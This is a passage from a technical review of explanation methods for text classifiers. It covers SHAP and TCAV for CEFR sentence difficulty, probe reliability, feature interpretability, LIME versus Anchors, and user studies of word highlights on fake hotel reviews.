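The transformers lead by 7 to 14 points of accuracy, less than the 19-point gap between BERT and the SVM on translated German. Part of their advantage is that they make smaller mistakes. The Hindi transformer classified only 46% of sentences correctly, about the same as the random forest, but its kappa was 0.82, while no traditional classifier exceeded 0.77. None of the accuracies is high, partly because difficulty is subjective and each sentence had few raters.

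### Ranking the hand-made features

Many of the features measure nearly the same thing, since a sentence with more words usually has more characters, syllables and nouns. Wong and Tanner therefore grouped the features by rank correlation, separately for each language, so that every pair within a group had an absolute correlation above 0.70. They kept only the feature in each group that correlated most strongly with the CEFR level. This left 59 features for English and 32 to 35 for each of the other languages.

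They then computed SHAP values for every test sentence and every level. The importance of feature *i* in classifier *m* is the average size of these values, ignoring their sign:

$$\text{Imp}_m(i)=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|S^{m}_{j,i,k}\bigr|$$

with *n* sentences and *K* = 6 levels. The three classifiers produce SHAP values on different scales, so Wong and Tanner ranked the features within each classifier and averaged the ranks. A feature that came first, second and sixth would score 3.

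The number of characters ranked in the top three in every language, and average word length in the top four. The type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) was always in the top seven. In English, the most important feature was the number of words with more than two syllables. A high character count pushed predictions away from A1 and towards C2, and its effect changed gradually across the levels in between, although the classifiers were trained without information about the order of the levels.

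### How correlated features share importance

For the two linear classifiers, Wong and Tanner used a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features, which can change the ranking considerably. Suppose a linear classifier gives character count a weight of 3 and noun count a weight of 0, the two correlate at 0.7, and a sentence is one standard deviation above average on both. Multiplying each weight by the distance from the average gives 3 for character count and 0 for noun count.

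The correlation-aware version instead uses the output expected once a feature's value is known. Knowing only that the noun count is high raises the expected character count by 0.7, and so the expected output by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. Noun count therefore contributes 2.1 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, for an average of 1.05. Character count gets the other 1.95, so more than a third of the credit goes to noun count, which the classifier ignores.

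Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in a linear model that predicted deaths within five years. Body mass index received importance although the model did not use it, because it correlates with waist size and other features that the model did use. They argue that the right version depends on the purpose. Someone who was refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model used, while a biologist looking for relevant genes may want credit spread over all the genes that carry the same information. By that reasoning, the correlation-aware version is better suited to finding which properties go with difficulty than to finding which features a classifier used.

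Grouping the features reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It ensures that features within a group correlate strongly, but features from different groups may too. In the French ranking, average characters per sentence came first and total characters second, although the two should almost always be equal in a collection of single sentences.

Keeping one feature per group also hides which other features it represents. If the counts of words, syllables and characters fall into one group, the explanation includes only the character count, and a teacher may conclude that the number of words doesn't matter. The groups also differ between languages, so a feature missing from the French list may be represented there by another feature. Listing the members of each group beside its representative would easily solve this.

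Retraining a model can also change the order of correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features correlate, no ranking can match each trained model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable features tied. The instability is strong in some kinds of model and much weaker in random forests, and averaging over three classifiers probably also reduces it. But Wong and Tanner report one ranking per language with no measure of its stability, so small differences in rank mean little.

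### From a feature to a direction inside the transformer

A transformer has no input called "number of characters", so SHAP can't score that feature directly. Wong and Tanner instead used TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced for image classifiers. It was first used to measure, for example, how much stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra.

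To test character count, Wong and Tanner took the 100 sentences with the most characters and 100 random sentences from a large pool. They ran both sets through the transformer and recorded, at each of its 12 layers, the vector that feeds the final classification. They then trained a logistic regression on these vectors to distinguish the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector *v*, which points from ordinary sentences towards long ones.

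The next step is to see whether the prediction changes along that direction. Let *h* be the vector that a sentence *x* produces at the chosen layer, and *p* the probability that the transformer gives to level *k*. The sensitivity of that level to the concept adds up, over all entries *i* of the vector, how fast *p* changes with the entry times the matching entry of *v*:

$$s(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_i}$$

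If this is positive, a tiny step towards "long sentence" raises the probability of level *k*. With *X* as the set of test sentences at that level, the TCAV score is the share of them for which this happens:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{\bigl|\{x\in X: s(x)>0\}\bigr|}{|X|}$$

A score of 0.5 means the direction has no consistent effect. Any two sets of sentences yield a direction, which may be meaningless, so Wong and Tanner repeated the procedure with 500 or 1,000 random sets per feature and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5.

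SHAP values give the size of a feature's contribution, while TCAV scores count only its sign, so a TCAV score of 0.95 could come from a direction that barely changes the probability. TCAV also gives the accuracy of the logistic regression, which shows how easily the feature can be read from the layer.

### Agreement in four languages, and none in Arabic

In the first six layers of the English BERT, steps towards more characters, more nouns or more long words mostly raised the probability of C2 and lowered that of A1. Type-token ratio and pronouns per word had the opposite effect, as in the SHAP results. The French model showed the same pattern in its last six layers, and the Russian model in three middle layers. XLM-R's scores swung from one layer to the next in all three languages. In Hindi, XLM-R gave the clearer pattern, which Wong and Tanner tentatively attributed to the small Hindi dataset.

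The researchers conclude that the transformers learned the same features that experts had chosen. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the researchers searched for runs of neighbouring layers in which the pattern held, and 12 layers and two models per language gave them many places to find one.

A bigger problem is that the ten features may all measure the same thing. The sentences with the most characters, nouns and prepositions are probably mostly the same long sentences. The two features with the opposite effect fit this explanation too. Type-token ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when no word repeats, which happens mainly in short sentences, and a high share of pronouns is easier to reach in a short sentence. A single direction from short to long, or from easy to hard, could produce the whole pattern.

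Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such concept vectors entangled. They showed with images that a TCAV score for one concept can include the effect of a related one, and they recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any score. Wong and Tanner list entanglement as a limitation of their study. One could check for it by building the noun concept from noun-rich sentences of average length.

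In Arabic, neither transformer showed a consistent pattern in any group of layers, even though the logistic regressions distinguished the top features' concept sentences from random ones with 90 to 98% accuracy. Wong and Tanner suggest that Arabic word formation, which fits roots into patterns, weakens the link between simple counts and difficulty. The kappa scores are consistent with that explanation. The transformer's lead was 0.20 in Arabic and at most 0.10 elsewhere, so the Arabic models may rely on something that the hand-made features miss.

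### What a layer contains and what the output depends on

The Arabic result is possible because a network's layers contain much information that later layers don't use. A probe, which is a small model trained to predict a property from a layer's activations, will use any direction that predicts the property, whether or not the network uses it.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out one way in which this happens. When a linear regression predicts a property from a layer's activity, the weight on each principal direction *v* (the directions along which the activity varies independently) is

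$$w=\frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n}$$

The numerator is the covariance between the activity and the property, *σ*² is the variance of the activity along *v*, *n* is the number of examples, and *λ* is a penalty on large weights. Suppose a direction that the network uses has covariance 1 and variance 4, and an unused direction has covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused direction. With *λ*/*n* = 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01.

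Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, by reading people's birth years from its activity. They then took the value along the probe's direction for one person, inserted it into the processing of another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved accordingly. The squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with the best penalty. In a small artificial transformer, the unpenalised probe was more accurate even on held-out data, but steering along it did almost nothing. Their mathematics covers regression on continuous quantities, not the logistic regressions in TCAV, but it is common for a probe to find information along a direction that the model makes little use of. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between concepts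 were often easy to read in Qwen3 14B along directions that had little control over its word predictions.

Unlike probing, TCAV checks whether a concept affects the model's output. But it uses a direction found by a probe, and a wrong direction can produce a false result. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a model that has two internal values and outputs the first minus the second. A concept that raises both equally has no effect on the output. But if the noise in the second value has ten times the variance of the noise in the first, the probe that best detects the concept gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1. TCAV then measures a sensitivity proportional to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which wrongly implies that the concept affects the output.

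The same error can hide a real influence. The missing pattern in Arabic could therefore mean that the transformers don't use these features, or that the logistic regressions found the wrong directions. Pahde and colleagues propose finding the direction by subtracting the average activity on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, which matched the true direction better in their image experiments. Trying this on the Arabic models would help show which explanation is right.

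### Names that few readers understand

Hand-made features are supposed to make up for lower accuracy with clear explanations. A count of characters does so, but the Uber index, which ranked in the top ten in Arabic, Hindi and Russian, does not. It measures variety of vocabulary as

$$U=\frac{(\log N)^2}{\log(N/V)}$$

where *N* is the number of words and *V* the number of distinct words. Its purpose is to correct the type-token ratio, which falls as texts get longer because common words recur. A sentence of 20 words, 18 of them distinct, has a ratio of 0.90, and one of 40 words with 34 distinct has 0.85. With logarithms to base 10, their Uber indices are nearly equal, at 37.0 and 36.4.

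Someone who reads "Uber index: 37.0" learns very little from it, partly because the score depends on the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the same sentence would score 85.2. The formula also divides by zero if no word repeats, which must happen often in single sentences, so the software has to substitute another value. The type-token ratio, the other measure of variety, pushed predictions towards easier levels, while the Uber index pushed them towards harder ones. A teacher who saw both in one explanation could reasonably conclude that a varied vocabulary makes a sentence both easier and harder.

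Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, offer terms for what goes wrong here. They worked mostly with tabular data and say that text needs its own discussion, but several of their distinctions still apply. They call a feature readable if its name uses words people know, understandable if it refers to something people can reason about, meaningful if people have grounds to connect it with the outcome, and simulatable if people could recompute it themselves. A character count meets all four criteria. The Uber index is simulatable for anyone who has the formula, but few teachers could reason about it.

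Zytek and colleagues showed explanations to social workers who use a linear model to help screen reports of child abuse. Experts had chosen the model's more than 400 features and named them in ordinary language, yet most of the confusion came from the features, not the model. "Role of child is sibling is FALSE" took effort to decode. Another feature, about missing parental birth dates, was clear but not meaningful, and one expert could not believe that two missing dates lower the risk. They also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found only one that had measured interpretability with users. Wong and Tanner did not test their explanations with teachers either.

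### Seventeen features for textual entailment

*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) applies hand-made features to a task that depends more on meaning. A logistic regression classifier decides whether one sentence makes another true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "A blonde woman is walking" entails "A person is walking". The classifier uses 17 features, which combine word embeddings with relations from ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge.

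The 17-feature classifier came close to neural models. On SICK, a standard set of about 10,000 sentence pairs, it reached 83%. Without the neutral pairs, which people find hardest to label, it reached 96%, against 98% for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 355 million parameters. With all three classes, on pairs whose labels a later re-annotation confirmed, it reached 85.9% and BERT reached 88.7%. On pairs whose labels changed, it reached 50.8% and BERT 29.4% when both were trained on the revised labels.

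Few of the 17 features are easy to understand. The most influential, according to SHAP, is also one of the simplest: the share of words in the first sentence that have a match in the second. Others have names such as "Information loss without equivalence and opposition alignments". The names and descriptions of hand-made features can also be inaccurate. For "Specificity Lexical Entropy Transfer", the description says the feature leaves out opposite and unrelated words, but the formula removes equivalent and more specific ones.

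The features also overlap. Removing the eight based mainly on word relations lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 78.2%, and removing the nine based on embeddings lowered it to 79.6%. Since either group alone is enough for most of the accuracy, how SHAP divides credit between them is partly arbitrary.

The classifier wrongly predicted, with 99.5% confidence, that "A woman in a red dress is putting away an instrument" entails that she is playing it. SHAP listed the features responsible, most of which measured how well the words of the two sentences matched. Torres-Moreno and colleagues traced the error to ConceptNet, which treats "instrument" and "playing" as synonyms. The 17 scores alone would not have revealed this, but they could trace it because a fixed rule computes each feature from data that anyone can look up.

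## Reviews: which words different models point to, and whether the words help people

Anyone who reads "The food was fresh" knows what "fresh" means, so words don't have the naming problem of the Uber index, and a program can highlight them in the text. But a reader can't tell from the highlights whether another classifier, or another way of calculating importance, would pick out different words. It is also unclear what people can do with the highlights. Researchers have studied both questions mostly with reviews of restaurants, products and hotels.

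### Ten words from each model

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared the top-ranked words of several classifiers trained on the same texts. The texts were 12,000 Yelp reviews, divided into those with four or five stars and those with one or two, single sentences from film reviews, and hotel reviews, some genuine and some invented.

The classifiers were a linear SVM, boosted decision trees, an LSTM with attention, and BERT. An LSTM is a type of neural network, common before transformers, that reads a text one word at a time. On Yelp, accuracy ranged from 88.8% for the trees to 95.5% for BERT, with the SVM at 92.3%.

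Each model has some built-in measure of importance. For the SVM it is the size of a word's weight, and for the trees it is how much splitting on the word reduced the training error. For the two neural networks, Lai and colleagues used attention. They also applied LIME and SHAP to every model. To compare two lists of top words, *A* and *B*, they used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both lists together:

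$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two ten-word lists that share five words contain 15 different words, so their similarity is 5/15 ≈ 0.33. *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022), a thesis that includes this study, gives the average similarities for the built-in lists on Yelp. The last column converts them into an approximate number of shared words.

| Pair of models | Average similarity | Shared words out of ten |
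|---|---|---|
| Two SVMs with different penalties on large weights | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| SVM and boosted trees | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| SVM and LSTM | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Boosted trees and LSTM | 0.19 | 3.2 |
| SVM and BERT | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| Boosted trees and BERT | 0.14 | 2.5 |

The neural models' lists differ from those of the SVM and the trees, and from each other. LSTM and BERT share fewer words than LSTM and the SVM do. Still, every pair of models shares more words than expected by chance. In a review with 80 different words, two random lists of ten would share 1.25 words on average.

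Shorter lists of important words did not overlap noticeably more than longer ones, although Lai and colleagues had expected more agreement on the few most important words. On the film sentences, the trees and the LSTM agreed on the top one or two words less often than random choices would. Overlap also tended to be lower in longer reviews, and the neural models' top words varied more from review to review.

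### Does the likeness come from the models or from LIME?

When Lai and colleagues replaced the built-in scores with LIME, the lists for the SVM and the LSTM became more alike on all three datasets. They think this is because LIME uses only a model's predictions, not its internal workings. If removing "favorite" makes two classifiers' predictions less positive, LIME will give the word a high score for both, even if one is a list of weights and the other a neural network. On this view, the similarity between the lists reflects a real similarity in how the models behave.

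If similar behaviour produced similar lists, the lists should overlap more on reviews that both models put in the same class. They generally did on the film sentences. But for LIME on Yelp, and for every method on the hotel reviews, the lists overlapped no more when the SVM and the LSTM agreed than when they disagreed, and sometimes less. This is weak evidence against this explanation, since two models can agree on a label and still react differently when words are removed.

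Some of the similarity probably comes from LIME itself. Lai and colleagues print the word lists for one review of a burrito restaurant. LIME's lists for all four models contain "fresh" and "favorite", which are plausible signs of a positive review. All four also contain "and", which appears in only one of the built-in lists. LIME deletes every copy of a word at once, and this review contains "and" three times. Deleting a frequent word changes the input more, whichever model is being explained, so the same common words could move up every list. Across the datasets, the top words from LIME and SHAP also usually had a mix of parts of speech closer to that of the whole text than the top words from the built-in scores did.

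The built-in lists may also exaggerate the differences between models. An SVM weight and an attention value are different quantities, so lists based on them could differ even if the models relied on the same words. In the burrito review, the choice of method affected the list more than the choice of model. BERT's attention and LIME lists share only the word "enough", while LIME's lists for BERT and the SVM share three words.

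Even for the SVM, whose weights are known exactly, the built-in and LIME lists share only five of ten words. The built-in list ranks words by weight alone, while LIME's scores also reflect how often a word occurs, and "the" occurs four times. The SVM also returned only labels, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME the values 0.999 and 0.001 in place of probabilities. These values therefore stayed the same until LIME removed enough words to change the label.

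A direct test would be to train two classifiers to give the same labels using different words, then check whether LIME's lists distinguish the two. LIME would probably pass if the classifiers were as simple as those in Ribeiro and colleagues' test, but nobody knows the correct list for networks like BERT.

### LIME and Anchors on a two-word rule

Explanation methods can disagree even about a classifier simple enough to write on one line. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares LIME with Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in 2018. Anchors looks for the shortest set of words that is enough to keep the prediction. To test a set, it makes copies of the text that keep those words and blank out each of the others with probability 1/2. The prediction must stay the same in at least 95% of the copies.

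Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good", and the review is "Food is very very very very good!" If Anchors holds only "good" fixed, the prediction changes only when all four occurrences of "very" disappear. This happens with probability (1/2)⁴ = 6.25%, so "good" alone keeps the prediction in 93.75% of the altered reviews. That is below the required 95%, so the explanation must also include "very". With a fifth "very", the probability that they all disappear falls to 3.1%, and "good" is enough by itself. In Lopardo and Garreau's experiment, adding one more "very" removed "very" from the explanation, although the classifier still required it. LIME gave both words the same importance however often they occurred.

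Another test used a rule that classifies a review as positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave weight to each, with the most on "good", while Anchors returned only "good".

For logistic classifiers that use TF-IDF values, the true contribution of each word is known, so Lopardo and Garreau could compare each explanation with an equally long list of the words that contributed most. For Anchors, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on film reviews from IMDB. LIME did better and was much faster on the IMDB reviews, taking 0.7 seconds per review while Anchors took 34.

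This comparison favours LIME, because it treats the largest contributions as the right answer and Anchors isn't designed to find those. As with Camburu's toy model, both kinds of explanation can be correct. Both methods display a review with a few highlighted words, and readers can't tell from the display whether those words are the most influential ones or merely enough for the prediction.

Highlights also can't show that a word is missing. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) tested this with texts whose label depended only on whether they contained the name "John" or a replacement such as "today". It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the words. For texts without "John", the average scores were more evenly spread, and the highest went to words at the beginning and end of the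 sentence and around the replaced name, though none of these words determined the label. SHAP can give a score to an absent word, but the text contains nothing to highlight.

### Spotting invented hotel reviews

People can easily tell that a restaurant review is positive, so studies of whether highlights help have used a harder task, which is telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The hotel reviews in Lai, Cai and Tan's comparison come from a dataset that Ott and colleagues built from genuine TripAdvisor reviews and fake ones, which they paid online workers to write about imagined stays at Chicago hotels. People can barely tell the two kinds apart, while a linear SVM is right about 87% of the time.

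Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 80 participants per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw three practice reviews with the answers and then judged 20 new ones. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest SVM weights, all in the same colour, so they did not show which class a word pointed to.

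| Shown with the review | People's accuracy (%) | Followed the SVM when it was right (%) | Followed the SVM when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | – | – |
| Ten highlighted words | 55.9 | – | – |
| Ten words, darker for larger weights | 57.6 | – | – |
| The SVM's label | 61.9 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| The label and ten random words, shaded | 69.3 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| The label and the ten top words, shaded | 72.5 | 79.4 | 74.1 |
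| The label and a statement that the SVM is 87% accurate | 74.6 | 81.1 | 69.8 |

Highlights alone raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain depended on the practice reviews. One participant noticed that "my" was highlighted many times in an invented practice review and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

Highlights seemed to help more when people also saw the SVM's predicted label, raising accuracy from 61.9% to 72.5%. But highlighting random words raised it by 7.4 points, so the real highlights added about three more. People also followed the SVM somewhat more often with the real highlights than with random ones.

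The last two columns show how the highlights worked. The top words made people follow the SVM 14 points more often when it was right, and also 14 points more often when it was wrong. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are how often people follow it when it is right and when it is wrong, then people's own accuracy is

$$a\,t_1+(1-a)(1-t_2)$$

With *a* = 0.87, this gives 61.8% for the label alone and 72.4% for the label with highlights, very close to the measured values. If people followed a classifier with *a* = 0.5 in the same way, they would be right about 53% of the time with or without highlights. The whole gain therefore came from people following a good classifier more often, not from noticing its mistakes. This calculation is rough because the SVM was wrong on only about 42 of the 320 test reviews, and because people might come to distrust a bad classifier.

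Other additions had a similar effect. Lai and Tan told some participants, falsely, that the SVM was only 50% accurate. These participants still followed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for those who saw the label without an accuracy figure. When Lai and Tan added that 50% means being correct 5 out of 10 times, the rate fell to 66.8%.

### Coloured words and tutorials

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried teaching people the patterns beforehand. They ran three preregistered experiments on the same reviews, each with 480 people. In the first, some participants had no tutorial, while others read guidelines taken from research papers, worked through ten example reviews with highlighted words, or did both. They all then judged 20 reviews without help. Accuracy was 54.6% with no tutorial and between 57.8% and 60.9% with one.

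People's opinions of the tutorials didn't match their results. Of those given guidelines with carefully chosen examples, 90% found the tutorial useful, and their accuracy was 59.2%. Only 61% of those given randomly chosen examples found them useful, though their accuracy was 60.9%, the highest of any group. The difference in opinion was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy between tutorials were not.

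In the second experiment, everyone had the combined tutorial, and the highlights came in two versions. With one colour for all ten words, accuracy was 57.8%, slightly below the 60.4% for people who saw no highlights. When red marked words that suggested an invented review and green marked words that suggested a genuine one, accuracy rose to 70.7%. Adding the SVM's label raised it to 72.3%, which was not a significant increase.

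Lai and colleagues conclude that coloured highlights help nearly as much as the label while leaving more of the decision to the person. However, the colours may simply reveal the label. In the paper's example, seven words are red and three are green, and the SVM's label is "deceptive". Anyone who goes by the more common colour gets the SVM's answer without considering the words. This would explain why one-colour highlights did not help and why adding the label to two-colour highlights helped so little. An experiment that showed people the colours but hid the words could test this.

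The third experiment compared words from the SVM with words from BERT. BERT was the more accurate classifier, at 90.9% against 86.3%. The thesis by Lai gives the results:

| Source of the ten highlighted words | People's accuracy, no tutorial (%) | People's accuracy, with tutorial (%) | Found the tutorial useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM weights, two colours | 64.1 | 72.8 | 85.0 |
| LIME applied to BERT, two colours | 59.2 | 64.9 | 57.5 |
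| BERT's attention, one colour | 54.1 | 58.2 | 47.5 |

The linear model's words helped people more, even though the model was less accurate. But the comparison with attention is mostly between two-colour and one-colour highlights, because attention values are never negative and so can't show which class a word points to. In the second experiment, people given a tutorial and one-colour SVM highlights were 57.8% accurate, almost the same as the 58.2% for BERT's attention in this experiment. The two groups had slightly different tutorials, but there is no sign that the SVM's words helped more when both sets of highlights used one colour.

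The eight-point gap between the SVM and LIME on BERT is more informative, since both used two colours. One likely reason for the gap is that the SVM's colours are consistent. "Chicago" has a single weight in the SVM, so it has the same colour in every review, and a person can learn that the word points to an invented one. LIME fits a new model for each review, and BERT may treat a word differently in different contexts, so "Chicago" could be red in one review and green in the next. Lai, Cai and Tan found that neural models' top words vary more, which would also make the pattern harder to learn. LIME's colours may also have matched BERT's label less often. Applying LIME to the SVM would have shown how much of the gap came from the explanation method, but the experiment didn't do this.

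In interviews with 16 graduate students, all 12 who had seen example reviews were confused about why certain words were signs of an invented or a genuine review, and they made up reasons to help them remember. A sensible explanation for "Chicago" is that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests name specific places, but highlighting the word doesn't show this. Someone who knew the reason could see that "Chicago" would mean something different in a review of a New York hotel, and so could correct the classifier where the pattern fails.

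Another experiment on these reviews, in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), also found that people did better after a tutorial and with explanations beside the text. But participants had just judged the same ten reviews without explanations, so rereading them may also have helped.

### Doing the task and understanding the model

The accuracy figures for hotel reviews measure how well people do the task, not how well they understand the classifier. Someone who copies the SVM's label will be right 87% of the time without knowing how it works. A person who understands that the SVM reacts to "Chicago" may decide that this is a poor reason and do worse by ignoring it.

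Forward simulation instead tests whether people understand the model, by asking them to predict its output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants guess the classifier's label for a hotel review and then edit the review to make the classifier less confident. Copying a label doesn't help with the editing, because participants need to know what the classifier would do with a different text.

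Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, separated several uses of explanations within one study. They explained a convolutional network, a neural network that detects short word sequences, on Amazon product reviews and on abstracts of scientific papers. They compared nine explanation methods, including two that chose at random, in three tasks:

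- People saw one text with highlights from two networks, one of them badly trained, and chose the more reasonable network.
- People saw only the top three pieces of evidence, without the text, and guessed its class. An answer counted as correct if it matched the network's prediction.
- People saw an uncertain prediction with the evidence for and against it, again without the text, and guessed the true class.

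A confident correct answer scored 1, an unsure one 0.5, and wrong answers got the same values with a minus sign. Half of the texts were ones that the network had classified wrongly. The average scores for LIME and for random words on the product reviews were:

| Task | LIME, network right | LIME, network wrong | Random words, network right | Random words, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better network | 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
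| Guess the prediction | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Guess the true class | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.53 | −0.43 |

The words LIME highlighted clearly showed people what the network had predicted but didn't help them judge whether it was right. In the third task, people appear to have accepted the displayed prediction regardless of the evidence, since random words gave almost the same scores. LIME's words were convincing even for wrong predictions, with a score of 0.64 in the second task. They would be useful to someone investigating what caused a network's errors, but could easily mislead someone deciding whether to accept a prediction.

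No method was clearly better than random words at helping participants spot the badly trained network on product reviews. On the scientific abstracts, two methods that highlighted phrases helped somewhat when both networks were right. These results are less encouraging than those of Ribeiro and colleagues with newsgroup posts. But the message headers in that experiment look odd in any list of words, whereas the second network for product reviews had only been stopped too early in training. Participants also preferred explanations with more highlighted pieces and disliked ones that ran across the end of a sentence, neither of which is much evidence of a network's quality.

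Random highlights can also seem like good reasons for a prediction. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) sent 56 people ten reviews that RoBERTa had labelled positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words that most affected the prediction according to the gradient. In the other five, they highlighted random words from outside the top five. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the label.

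On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the 5 real explanations and 2.59 of the 5 random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people invent a connection once they know the label. Some participants may also have said yes because the label itself fitted the review, and a random choice can still land on words that express an opinion. With only ten reviews, a few such cases could affect the result. Because participants accepted 52% of the random explanations, the 80% acceptance rate for real ones can't be taken as a measure of understanding.

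### Newer studies of highlights

In *HoT* (2025), language models answered arithmetic and reading questions and highlighted the facts from the question that each step of the answer used. People checked these answers faster than the same answers without highlights. The highlights are part of the model's answer, not importance scores, so they show people where to look but not what influenced the model. Faster checking is useful only if people still catch the wrong answers, and the paper cites an earlier finding that poor highlights make people less accurate at classifying texts.

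In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), a simple word-based classifier decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and showed the five words that contributed most. Some participants could correct that list. Giving feedback affected how accurate people thought the classifier was and how much they trusted it, and the effect depended on how subjective the task was. These effects are on people's impressions of the classifier, whereas participants in Ribeiro and colleagues' study made a classifier measurably better by striking out words.

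The closest successor to the hotel experiments is *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which compared highlighted words with explanations written in sentences for identifying fake reviews. The vast majority of participants judged the highlights negatively. They mainly complained that nothing connected the words to any reasoning, which had also confused the graduate students six years earlier. A few people liked highlights for a quick look. Others suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why each one mattered.

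This is a good argument for giving reasons along with words, but it doesn't show that the reasons will improve people's decisions. The tutorial that people liked best in 2020 worked no better than the others. Written reasons also need their own test of faithfulness, because a sentence saying that real guests name specific places would make "Chicago" a much more convincing highlight, even if the classifier had learned the word from a coincidence in the data.

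## Single words, word pairs and phrases compared on the same tests

The highlights that people found hard to interpret were mostly single words, and a single word is often too small a unit. Neither word in "not good" has the meaning of the phrase. In a review of an electronic product, all three words of "still holding strong" are needed to express praise for its durability. Tasks that compare two texts have a similar problem, but the related words are in different texts. "Two men are walking" contradicts "Two women are running", but highlighting "men" doesn't show that it conflicts with "women".

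The problem with longer units is that there are too many of them. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, point out that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences. In 8,530 training texts from film reviews, they counted 16,631 different words, 93,921 two-word sequences and 147,426 three-word sequences, 93% of which occurred only once. A classifier can learn very little about a phrase from one example, and an ordinary n-gram classifier has no weight for a phrase that was absent from its training texts.

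### Giving each unit the same number of words

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), also a chapter of Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compares explanations made of single words, word pairs and phrase pairs. Its two tasks, SNLI and FEVER, have two-part inputs, and each pair takes one word or phrase from each part. SNLI, like SICK, consists of sentence pairs for textual entailment. In FEVER, the classifier makes the same three-way decision about a claim and a passage of evidence from Wikipedia. The classifiers were BERT and BART, another transformer, with F1 scores between 84.9 and 89.5.

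Sun and colleagues calculated importance with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, each of which has a version for pairs. The pair version of the Shapley value averages what each word adds when the other is already present. For the small classifier from the first section, their formula gives the pair "not" and "good" a score of −1.0, although the weight on the two-word feature is −2.5. Without that feature, the pair would still score +0.25 from the weights of the separate words, so a high pair score doesn't prove that two words interact.

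*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) introduced the method that produces the phrase pairs. The method treats words as points in a network and word-pair scores as the strength of the links between them. The Louvain algorithm then looks for groups of closely linked words. Neighbouring words in a group form a phrase, and a phrase pair's score is the average of the word-pair scores inside it.

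A phrase pair contains more words than a single-word explanation, so deleting it normally has a larger effect. Sun and colleagues corrected for this with a dynamic threshold. For each text, they counted the different words in the top phrase pairs, then allowed the other two kinds of explanation the same number of words. If the top phrase pair is "Two women" and "Two men", the single-word explanation gets its four highest-ranked words, and the word-pair explanation gets enough pairs to cover four words.

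### Which unit won which test

Two datasets, two models and three scoring methods make 12 comparisons. For faithfulness, the table shows how many comparisons each unit won. The other rows are averages over all 12.

| Test | Single words | Word pairs | Phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, wins | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, wins | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Agreement with people on words (0–100) | 64.9 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
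| The same for random choices | 68.4 | 71.1 | 71.0 |
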